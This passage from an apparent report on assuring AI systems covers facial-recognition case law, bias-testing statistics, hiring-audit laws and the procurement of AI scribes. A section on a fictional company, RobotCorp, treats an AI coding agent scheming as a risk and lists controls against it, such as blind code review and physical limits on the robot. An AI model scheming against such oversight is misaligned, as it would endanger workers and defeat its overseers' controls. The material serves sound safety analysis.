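| Data protection | The group holds only the data it needs and keeps them secure | Deletion records; results of security tests |
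| Notice | Patients know that software is recording them | Interviews with a sample of patients after their appointments |
| Route to challenge | A patient can refuse the recording or have a wrong note corrected | Trial requests, with the time staff took to deal with each |

Some of these claims are about facts the group can measure, but others require judgement, proportionality most of all. When a public body interferes with a right such as privacy, British courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive one would do, and whether the result is a fair balance between the individual and the community. If doctors could dictate equally good notes in a minute after each appointment, the group would struggle to show that no less intrusive measure would do, however accurate the assistant was.

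### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and posts at public events. Software measured each passing face and compared it with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two images and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The system immediately deleted the facial data of anyone who didn't match. Over about 50 deployments it may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of them of people who were of no interest to the police.

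Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist. The High Court dismissed his challenge in 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and the Court of Appeal upheld three of them in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

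The first reason the police lost was that their own rules left officers too much discretion. An interference with private life has to be "in accordance with the law", which means that published rules must limit officials' discretion. The force's documents allowed watchlists to include wanted people, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought this last category could cover anyone who interested the police. The force also set no limit on where officers could use the cameras. It had written only that it had tried them at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges suggested that a proper rule might require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the location.

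The police had never defined what a safety case would call their operating context, and that vagueness was itself unlawful. DeepMind's reviewers similarly complained that the phrase "internal deployment" was vague.

The police won on proportionality. The potential benefits were great, and the effect on Bridges was slight because the system discarded his data almost at once and no officer saw them. His lawyers wanted the court to also consider the effect on everyone else who had walked past. The judges replied that a negligible effect does not become more serious because many people experience it, and that the balance was not "a question of simple multiplication". However, they were judging the system's use on two particular days, and they accepted that it may be right to consider the effect on everyone when somebody challenges a general policy. This part of the ruling therefore gives limited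 support to a force that plans permanent cameras.

### The missing check for bias

Public bodies in Britain, including the police and the NHS, must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In Bridges, the court held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. The claimant had not alleged that it was, and the court saw no clear evidence of bias.

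They offered three answers. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. The supplier said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but kept the details secret. And a person checked every match before anyone acted on it.

The officer's figures show why the court was not satisfied. The software had produced 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women, but nobody knew how many men and women had passed the cameras. If 60% of the crowd were men, the two groups had almost the same rate of false alerts. If 70% were men, the rate for women was about 58% higher. The police could not recover these numbers because the system had deleted the data to protect privacy. The judges accepted this, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias and that someone needed to test for it. A police force could run such a test without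 keeping strangers' faces, for example by having volunteers of known sex and ethnicity walk past the cameras.

The police could not delegate their duty to the supplier, although the supplier's secrecy may have been commercially understandable. The supplier had also made its statement in response to the lawsuit, but the duty applies before and during a decision. The judges noted that the people doing the human check could make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers. The hospital group would have the same difficulty if it bought the assistant on the supplier's word that accents make no difference and relied on clinicians to catch errors.

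The High Court had been more lenient partly because the deployment was a trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and thought it could be "all the more important" to gather such information before or during a trial. It ordered no compensation or ban, only a formal declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which both sides had agreed was enough.

### Impact assessments

An organisation writes an impact assessment before it starts using a system, to work out whom the system might harm and what to do about it. British law requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the organisation describes what it will do with the data, assesses the risks and sets out measures to reduce them.

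The EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies and some private organisations that use high-risk systems, such as banks that score credit. They must describe how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, how it might harm those groups, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment covers more than privacy. For example, a bank might find that its software protects applicants' data but turns down people who have recently moved to the country.

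South Wales Police took their data protection assessment fairly seriously. They acknowledged that people might find facial recognition intrusive, explained how it worked, and stated that they meant to scan as many faces as possible. They also listed the conditions for interfering with privacy lawfully and concluded that they met them. The court held that they didn't, because the rules on watchlists and locations were too loose. The assessment therefore failed as well, since the police had not considered the risks from those loose rules or how to reduce them.

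The force's equality assessment was weaker. It dated from April 2017, was headed "Initial Assessment" and raised no concerns. The police never did another, although the equality duty continues for as long as the system is in use. The judges repeated an established principle that public bodies must carry out this duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", and that ticking boxes isn't enough.

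Suppose the hospital group's assessment contains the entry "Less accurate notes for patients with strong accents. Risk: low. Safeguard: clinicians check every draft." A manager could write this without knowing anything about the assistant. The entry becomes evidence if the file also contains error rates by accent, a test of whether clinicians catch errors planted in these patients' drafts, and a dated decision based on the results, such as delaying the rollout at two clinics until they have better microphones. A reviewer can check any assessment by picking a risk marked "low" and asking the people who wrote it what result would have made them mark it "high". If they can't answer, they probably never tested the risk.

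Evidence that the public was notified also needs scrutiny. South Wales Police announced its facial recognition deployments on social media, put up large signs and handed out cards. But Bridges, who challenged the deployments in court, said he had seen no sign before he came close to the van, and the court thought it reasonable to suppose that many people never knew the cameras had scanned them. Photographs can prove that the police displayed signs, but finding out how many people noticed them would require interviews with passers-by.

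Whether someone can challenge a deployment can also depend on what records the operator keeps. The police deleted each watchlist within 24 hours, so a person who asked a week later whether they had been on it could not have found out. From October 2018, the police recorded enough to reconstruct old watchlists.

### Police facial recognition in 2026

Since *Bridges*, a police force that uses live facial recognition has needed a published policy that limits who can go on a watchlist and where officers can deploy the cameras. It also needs a data protection assessment that addresses those limits, and evidence about bias that it has obtained or verified for itself. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster reports that forces still work in different ways.

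Live facial recognition cameras are becoming permanent in some places. From October 2025 to March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police tested cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year.

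These figures help with proportionality, because a force has to show benefits that can be weighed against the intrusion. The arrests are stronger evidence than the fall in crime, which might have happened anyway. The Home Office gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. A court would also want to know how many false alerts there were and how many people officers stopped by mistake. The campaign group Big Brother Watch points to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

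The Metropolitan Police plan to install dozens of these cameras in central London by the end of 2026. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that they will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, so within days they could scan as many as the whole South Wales trial did. The South Wales policy allowed up to one false alert per 1,000 faces. At that limit, scanning 300,000 faces a day would produce 300 false alerts, and officers would have to check each one in seconds.

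On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate on police use of facial recognition. It had consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The law would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. It would also create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area".

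That last condition responds to the court's concern about location, but it is looser than the rule the judges had suggested, because wanted people could always be present in a place like Soho on a Saturday night. Webster welcomes the plans but asks how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill.

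The civil liberties group Liberty wants the Metropolitan Police to pause its use of facial recognition until Parliament passes legislation. Bridges doesn't require a pause, because the court accepted that a force's own published policy can be enough. But until legislation is in place, each force has to be able to defend its own policy in court.

The government says that the software on the vans it funds has already been independently tested. Anyone relying on such a test should ask which settings it covered, because most systems let the user change the threshold for a match. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but causes more false alerts, which may increase more for some groups than for others.

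### A disparity test with numbers

The simplest way to look for discrimination is to compare how often a system selects people from different groups. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 48% of the men who apply and 36% of the women. The ratio of the two rates is 36 ÷ 48, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths guideline, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. To judge that, an analyst divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between samples. If each group has n people, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share selected from both groups together, here 0.42.

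| People in each group | Men and women selected | Ratio | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 and 36 | 0.75 | 7.0 points | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 4,800 and 3,600 | 0.75 | 0.7 points | 17 |

Statisticians usually call a difference significant if it is at least about two standard errors. After a pilot with 100 people in each group, the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference. With true rates of 48% for men and 36% for women, the pilot had only about a 40% chance of producing a significant result. After wide use, chance could no longer explain the same gap, and 1,200 more women would have gone forward if the tool had selected them at the men's rate.

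Each measure can mislead when used alone. If a tool treats two groups of 100 identically and selects 42% of each on average, the ratio of their selection rates will still fall below 0.8 nearly one time in five. With 10,000 people in each group, rates of 48% and 46.5% differ by more than two standard errors, although the ratio is 0.97 and few people would call the gap large. A useful report gives the ratio, the standard error and the number of people in each group.

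Averages can also hide a disparity. Suppose the tool selects 60% of Black men, 40% of white men, 40% of Black women and 60% of white women, and each group has the same number of applicants. The overall selection rate is then 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike, but Black women are selected at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

The hospital group can use the same method on errors. Suppose the assistant handles the accents of 2% of patients badly, and 10% of their drafts contain a minor error, compared with 5% for everyone else. The pilot of 2,000 consultations would include about 40 with these patients, and about four of those drafts would contain an error. The difference between the two groups would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is easy to dismiss. If auditors instead checked 2,000 drafts from each group, the difference would be about six standard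 errors. These patients have 80,000 consultations a year across the hospital group, which is more than enough for that sample.

A disparity is not always unlawful. An American employer can defend one by showing that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. A courier company, for example, may need people who can lift heavy boxes, but it would have to show that its hiring software measures that ability.

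### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires disparity tests for hiring software. An employer may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

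The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor decides how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out certain periods of past data if the published summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also found problems with the reliability of the data and with the groups that audits include. They work for a company that makes auditing software, but they collected and analysed audits conducted under the law.

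Few employers seem to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators looked for audits by 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Employers have "unfettered discretion" to make that decision, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). When an employer has no published audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has no tool or is hiding a biased one.

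City officials also had trouble identifying breaches of Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI in hiring. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the city department that enforces the law had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department found breaches especially hard to identify when an employer had not disclosed that it used AI. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

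A published audit is moderate evidence about the groups and dates it covers, but one can infer very little from the absence of an audit. Requiring employers to register every tool, including those they consider exempt, would make missing audits much easier to investigate.

### Mobley v Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV (2026), *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale (2026), *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He is suing the software's supplier, although the jobs were at other companies.

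In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims against Workday, including disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this "odd", since the California company might then have to answer to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The decision doesn't establish that the software is biased.

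One man's rejections, however many, can't establish that either, because he may have been unsuited to the jobs or faced strong competition. The useful evidence would be selection rates by race, age and disability for similarly qualified applicants, and perhaps only the supplier can produce enough of it. Suppose 100 employers use the same tool, and each has 100 applicants from each of two groups, with the rates of 48% and 36% from the earlier example. Each employer would typically see a difference of about 1.7 standard errors and could reasonably put it down to chance. Anyone who combined all the employers' records would see a difference of about 17 standard errors. The supplier would then find it hard to argue that only its customers should have checked. An employer can protect itself by requiring the supplier, in the contract, to run this combined test and share the results.

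### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and covers automated decision-making. It applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

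With less than a month to go, companies face some uncertainty about enforcement. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on the 26th. His department said it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and doesn't define those words. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have asked for stronger rules.

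Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April to challenge the earlier law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still treats 1 January as the deadline. A company that uses AI to make important decisions about people in Colorado would be unwise to count on a delay.

Crenshaw lists meaningful human review among the duties with the greatest impact. Bridges shows that a court may give little weight to an untested human check, so an employer may need more than a written policy that a manager reviews the tool's rejections. The employer could adapt the hospital group's planted-error test by secretly adding 50 applications from clearly qualified people to the rejections. If the managers reverse only three of these rejections, the software is making the decisions despite the policy.

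## What clients check before they buy

A client has the best chance of getting evidence from a supplier before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Buyers call the checks at this stage due diligence. The hospital group has to define the use, ask the supplier for evidence, test the assistant on the group's own consultations and agree contract terms. It has to repeat some of these checks whenever the assistant changes or clinicians change how they use it.

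### Defining the use

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy but had not evaluated them adequately, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The auditor reviewed tests in which each scribe listened to two simulated consultations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 made an error or omission in at least one consultation, and that 17 missed key details. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine invented information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

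A pass on two consultations would have meant little, because a scribe that makes a mistake in one consultation in ten has an 81% chance of getting through both without a mistake. Twenty failures out of 20 are much stronger evidence, unless the two conversations were unusually hard.

Supply Ontario's scoring helps explain the approvals. It based 30% of a supplier's score on presence in Ontario and 4% on the accuracy of its notes, according to ClawdBytes (2026). Controls on bias counted for 2%, threat and privacy assessments for another 2%, and a common security report called SOC 2 for 4%. There were no minimum marks, so a supplier could score zero on accuracy and all these safeguards and still get 88%. The auditor recommended heavier weights and minimum pass marks for accuracy, bias and security, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Supply Ontario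 replied that its weighting was appropriate.

Pass marks matter more than the weights given to each criterion, because a low price can't make up for a wrong drug in a draft note. The hospital group should write down its intended use and its pass marks before it sees any product. The use might be "drafting notes for clinicians to check in adult outpatient clinics, including consultations with an interpreter, with no suggested diagnoses". The pass marks can come from the assurance case, such as fewer than one serious error per 1,000 drafts. If the group sets them after a good demonstration, it will tend to choose marks that the product it liked can meet.

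### Asking the supplier for evidence

With the use defined, the group can ask for specific documents and decide in advance which answers would end the purchase.

| Request | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| A written statement of the product's intended use and medical device status | The supplier advertises suggested diagnoses but has not registered the product as a device |
| The DCB0129 safety case and hazard log for the current version | The supplier has none, or promises to write one after the sale |
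| Rates of errors and omissions in real consultations, with the number of notes, who checked them, and results by accent, speech disorder and use of an interpreter | The supplier offers only a benchmark score and refuses a local test |
| A list of every company that handles the recordings, and how long each keeps them | The supplier can't name them all, or insists on training its software on recordings without a legal ground |
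| The full record of one test consultation | The supplier can't tell which version wrote the note |
| The rules for updates, including updates to the language model behind the product | The supplier won't give notice of changes |
| Serious incidents at other customers, and what the supplier changed afterwards | The supplier refuses to answer |

Other weak answers are reasons to narrow the purchase. For example, if the supplier has no results for patients with speech disorders, the group could exclude their consultations until it has tested some.

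NHS England also suggests asking whether the assistant builds its summary from phrases in the transcript or writes new text, which gives it more scope to invent things. Another of its questions is whether the clinician can see the transcript. A clinician who can't see it must check the draft from memory, which is least reliable at the end of a long clinic, when several patients have described similar symptoms.

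The group has to check the answers itself, because NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers and their evidence but leaves all assurance to the local organisation. The entry conditions are also unclear. NHS England's official notice for the registry, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, requires registration as a Class I medical device, and the law firm Bird & Bird writes that suppliers will generally need device registration to be listed. But the guidance asks for it only "as applicable", and by the medicines regulator's examples a simple scribe isn't a device. The phrase "registered medical device" on a sales page is therefore not proof that anyone outside the company has tested the notes.

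NHS buyers also depend on suppliers for much of their evidence. According to *When Innovation Leaves People Behind*, NHS procurement rules require suppliers to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness, but not to disclose fully the data and methods they used to train their models. Buyers can do without most of that information if they can test the product themselves, but they need the supplier's cooperation to test it.

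Buyers sometimes pull out. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* reports that one NHS trust abandoned a planned trial of a major American supplier's AI scribe after concerns about whether it complied with NHS England's requirements.

### What certificates attest

Suppliers often answer a request for evidence with a certificate. Each of the common ones is useful for some questions and irrelevant to others.

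| Certificate or report | What an assessor examined | What the hospital group still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality; a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period | Whether the notes are accurate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier's management system for AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk | Whether those procedures led to a good product for outpatient clinics |
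| AIUC-1 | Technical tests of an AI agent, repeated every quarter | Whether the tests covered this use, and how clinicians treat the drafts |

A supplier could honestly hold all three while its assistant records "no chest pain" as "chest pain" for patients with a certain accent, because none of the assessors had set out to measure such errors.

Quarterly retesting is better than an annual certificate, but an AI product can change the day after a test. If the supplier released a faulty version that day, the group could use it in about a million consultations before the next test.

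Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American accountants' institute and the company behind AIUC-1, which pairs their two assessments. She advises executives to find out who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. She also advises extra scrutiny of any assessor who helped design the controls. Desai runs a firm that sells assessments, so she benefits when companies want them, but her questions apply equally to her own firm's reports. For the assistant, the most revealing question is what the assessor left out. A certificate that covers the supplier's office network but not the language model is of little help with either privacy or accuracy.

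Hospitals that buy AI can now seek a certificate too. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary one in June 2026 for how they use AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). It covers governance, data management, bias, safety monitoring and staff training. A patient might reasonably find this more reassuring than a supplier's certificate, since many failures happen in the clinic, but it applies to the hospital's general arrangements and not to a particular AI scribe.

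### Testing on the buyer's own data

Most American hospitals report testing at least some of their AI on their own patients. There are good surveys of predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital, but nobody has a comparable count for AI scribes.

Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of the hospitals that used AI models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. The 2023 survey covered 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks.

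In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report higher figures from the same survey and the following year's.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that checked | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
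| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, because their figures are close to those for that group. Their result doesn't mean that 56% of hospitals never looked for bias. The trend is encouraging, but the hospitals were describing their own work, and a "check" could be anything from a proper audit to a quick look at a supplier's chart. In 2024, 15% of the hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias.

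Scribes have since spread much faster than these models did. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from consultations, at 73%. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from companies other than their records supplier. Hospitals that build their own predictive models are more likely to test them, so heavy reliance on bought products is a reason to expect less testing of scribes.

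Smaller surveys suggest that buyers know they have trouble checking AI products. In late 2025 Black Book Research asked 182 hospital leaders about AI, and 80% said that suppliers' claims were hard to verify without formal governance (Advisory Board (2025)). Seventy per cent had seen at least one pilot fail because of poorly chosen outcomes, a bad fit with how staff work, or gaps in the data. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on just over two dozen health system leaders, also reports significant gaps in validation and a lack of places to test. These are opinions from small samples, and people who answer a survey on AI governance may care about it more than most.

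A local test reveals more when it measures different kinds of failure separately. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes a legal research tool that looks up cases and statutes, then writes an answer for a lawyer. Testers found that the retrieved sources supported a high share of the claims in each answer, but that the tool often failed to find the most relevant sources. A lawyer could therefore check every citation, find nothing wrong, and still miss the case that decided the matter.

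The same two measures suit a note-writer. Suppose a patient mentions a cough and a penicillin allergy, and the draft contains only the cough. The draft scores 100% for support because everything in it is true, but it contains only one of the two important facts. An auditor who reads the draft first and then checks each statement against the recording will tend to miss the allergy. The group should have auditors list the important facts from the recording before they see the draft.

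Resaro, which sells this kind of testing, also tested a chatbot that answers the public's questions about crime statistics in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The interior ministry planned to launch it weeks before a state election, when a wrong figure could have done political damage. The testers graded it from A to E on 12 qualities, including factual accuracy, resistance to manipulation and how it handled misspelt or irrelevant questions. Officials could also read individual questions and answers where it had done badly. The minister approved the launch using the results. Resaro reports that the chatbot has since performed in line with expectations, but it is describing its own success and gives no count of wrong answers since the launch. Grading each quality separately still has a clear advantage over Ontario's scoring, because officials can see a bad grade even when the other grades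 are good.

For its own test, the group could play 1,000 recordings to each of three competing assistants and have auditors compare the drafts without knowing which product produced them. Suppose one assistant makes a minor error in 5% of drafts and another in 7%. The difference would be just under two standard errors, so 2,000 recordings would be safer. Even 2,000 would be too few to establish the rate of serious errors, but 1,000 would be enough to identify a product that regularly gets drugs wrong. The suppliers shouldn't receive the recordings beforehand, since they could adjust their products to do well on them.

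Playing recordings doesn't test whether clinicians catch the scribe's errors. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of which address them directly. Those 13 treat the clinician's review as the central safeguard, but Atiku found that official guidance doesn't define what support clinicians need to catch an omission or an invented detail. He recommends protected time for review. If a proper check takes one minute, checking 4 million notes a year takes about 67,000 hours, or the work of roughly 40 full-time clinicians. A supplier should subtract that minute from the time savings it promises, and the group should find out in the pilot whether clinicians have time for the check.

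### RobotCorp and the missing component safety case

The hospital's supplier is also a buyer, because it builds its assistant on another company's language model. It would like to give its customers evidence about that model but has very little.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explored this position with a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work beside people in factories and laboratories, and its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers and tried to use that safety case.

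RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety argument, even apart from the flaws that outside reviewers had found in it. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and depended on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The thresholds also differed. The reviewers had taken DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. RobotCorp also counted any death, or more than one injury, as unacceptable, so a robot that killed one worker would breach its limit without contradicting DeepMind's claim.

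The team therefore had to design its own protection. It limited the agent to the product development team and proposed, among other controls, that:

- software would block any code that didn't correspond to an approved requirement;
- two engineers would review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation of it;
- physical limits on the robot would hold whatever the code told it to do.

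After any change to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, the agent could only propose code until the company had tested it again.

RobotCorp aimed to keep the chance of unacceptable harm over three months below one in 10,000. The team allotted half of this risk to deliberate misuse by people, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter, or one in 40,000, to scheming. It acknowledged that nobody had derived the one-in-10,000 figure from anything. The target is also less strict than it sounds, because if 1,000 independent companies each just met it, the chance of at least one case of unacceptable harm in a year would be about one in three.

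The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence. For a real buyer, that would be a useful result, and much cheaper than discovering a flaw in the argument afterwards. But RobotCorp is fictional, and the team tested none of its controls. One of the researchers had also led the outside review of DeepMind's case, so the team already had some familiarity with it. The exercise shows fairly clearly that one published case couldn't be reused, but it provides no evidence that the replacement would work.

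Barrett and colleagues propose that AI developers supply component safety cases. A component safety case covers one part, such as a model, and is written so that the builder of a larger system can rely on it. Makers of electronic parts for cars, railways and industrial machines already supply something similar. A component safety case for an AI model would include the conditions under which its claim holds, the known ways in which the model fails or could be attacked, and test results for an exact version. The supplier of the note-writer might have learned, for instance, that the model tends to fill in a missing list with "none", and could then have designed the allergy screen differently.

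Developers have some reasonable objections. A language model has more uses than anyone can list, unlike a chip that controls brakes, which has only a few functions. A detailed account of how a model fails would help attackers, and a developer can't keep it confidential if it goes to every customer. The evidence would also go out of date quickly, since a new version needs new tests. Barrett and colleagues themselves doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models can't cause harm, and they know of no component case based on a model's good intentions.

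Buyers should worry that a developer could protect itself by writing a condition such as "a qualified person must verify every output", which the hospital can't fully meet at 4 million consultations a year. The document would then mainly help the developer in court. Some hospitals would also copy the component case into their own files without reading it, as at least one NHS hospital has done with another hospital's safety case.

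Publishing conditions of use and common failures would help even without a complete safety case, and none of these objections is a good argument against it. The security details could go only to companies that build products for risky uses. The objection about the range of uses is the hardest to answer. The best response is probably to write component cases for a few common uses, such as summarising medical conversations, and make no claim about the rest.

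### Contract terms

Until developers supply such evidence, the buyer has to get what protection it can from the contract. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends reviewing how data move between companies, notice of incidents and model changes, warranties, limits on liability, insurance, and help when the contract ends. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns that clinics commonly can't get back data that have gone into a company's training process, so ownership has to be clear before the first recording.

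For the note-writer, four terms would do most of the work.

**Notice of updates.** The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the language model, its instructions or the product's functions, and lets the group test the new version first. The group may stay on the old version for another 90 days. The supplier can install urgent security fixes at once if it explains them the same day. The supplier needs a matching promise from the company that provides the language model.

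**Logs and audits.** The group can obtain the records for any consultation within a day, including the model version, and can take a full copy of the records when the contract ends. It may test the product at any time and publish the results. Without the right to publish, a hospital that finds a dangerous fault may be unable to warn other hospitals. The group can also bring in an outside auditor after a serious incident.

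**Performance.** The contract sets limits on errors and states what happens when the product exceeds them, from a repair deadline to suspension without charge. NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example target. That allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, which could all fall on one working day and affect 11,000 consultations. The group should define availability during clinic hours and limit how long any single outage can last.

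**Liability.** Software contracts often limit how much a supplier can owe. Suppose the group pays £2 million a year, the limit is one year's fees, and a single fault leads to £5 million in successful claims. The group would bear £3 million even if the fault was entirely the supplier's. An indemnity, a promise to cover such losses, is worth no more than the supplier's money and insurance. NHS England warns that liability may default to the hospital if the supplier doesn't have enough cover, although the hospital could still sue the supplier. If the group designs its own note templates, the contract should state who is responsible for errors they cause.

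Favorable contract terms can't make up for bad evidence, because compensation arrives years after an injury and a right to audit doesn't help if the group never uses it.

### Reviewing after changes

A notice of change is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. If auditors check 400 drafts a week, they can check about 1,700 in a 30-day notice period and could easily detect a doubling in minor errors. But repeating the 10,000-draft audit that supports the group's limit on serious errors would take 25 weeks, and by then a supplier with quarterly releases would have replaced the version being audited.

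The group has to match the test to the change. A quick check is enough for new button colours. If the supplier has altered the assistant's instructions, the group can rerun its recorded consultations and compare the results. The group should treat a new language model as a new product and run the full audit and another planted-error test. Clinicians should keep using the old version until the new one passes. RobotCorp has a stricter version of this rule. If the supplier replaces the language model every three months, the group will need either more auditors or a different supplier.

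The group's own changes need the same treatment. Opening a children's clinic or cutting appointments from 15 minutes to 10 can undermine the original evidence even if the software stays the same. The group should record the purchase decision, its unresolved risks and the events that would reopen it, so that a manager who joins two years later knows that the arrangement for clinics with interpreters was a deliberate condition.

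### Small clients and the assurance market

A family doctor's practice with four clinicians can do very little of this. It has no auditors, and a large supplier is unlikely to rewrite a standard contract for it. The Black Book survey found a similar divide among American hospitals. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals, whose budgets are already smaller. Resaro expects a two-tier system in which the organisations least able to test for a failure would also have the most trouble absorbing it.

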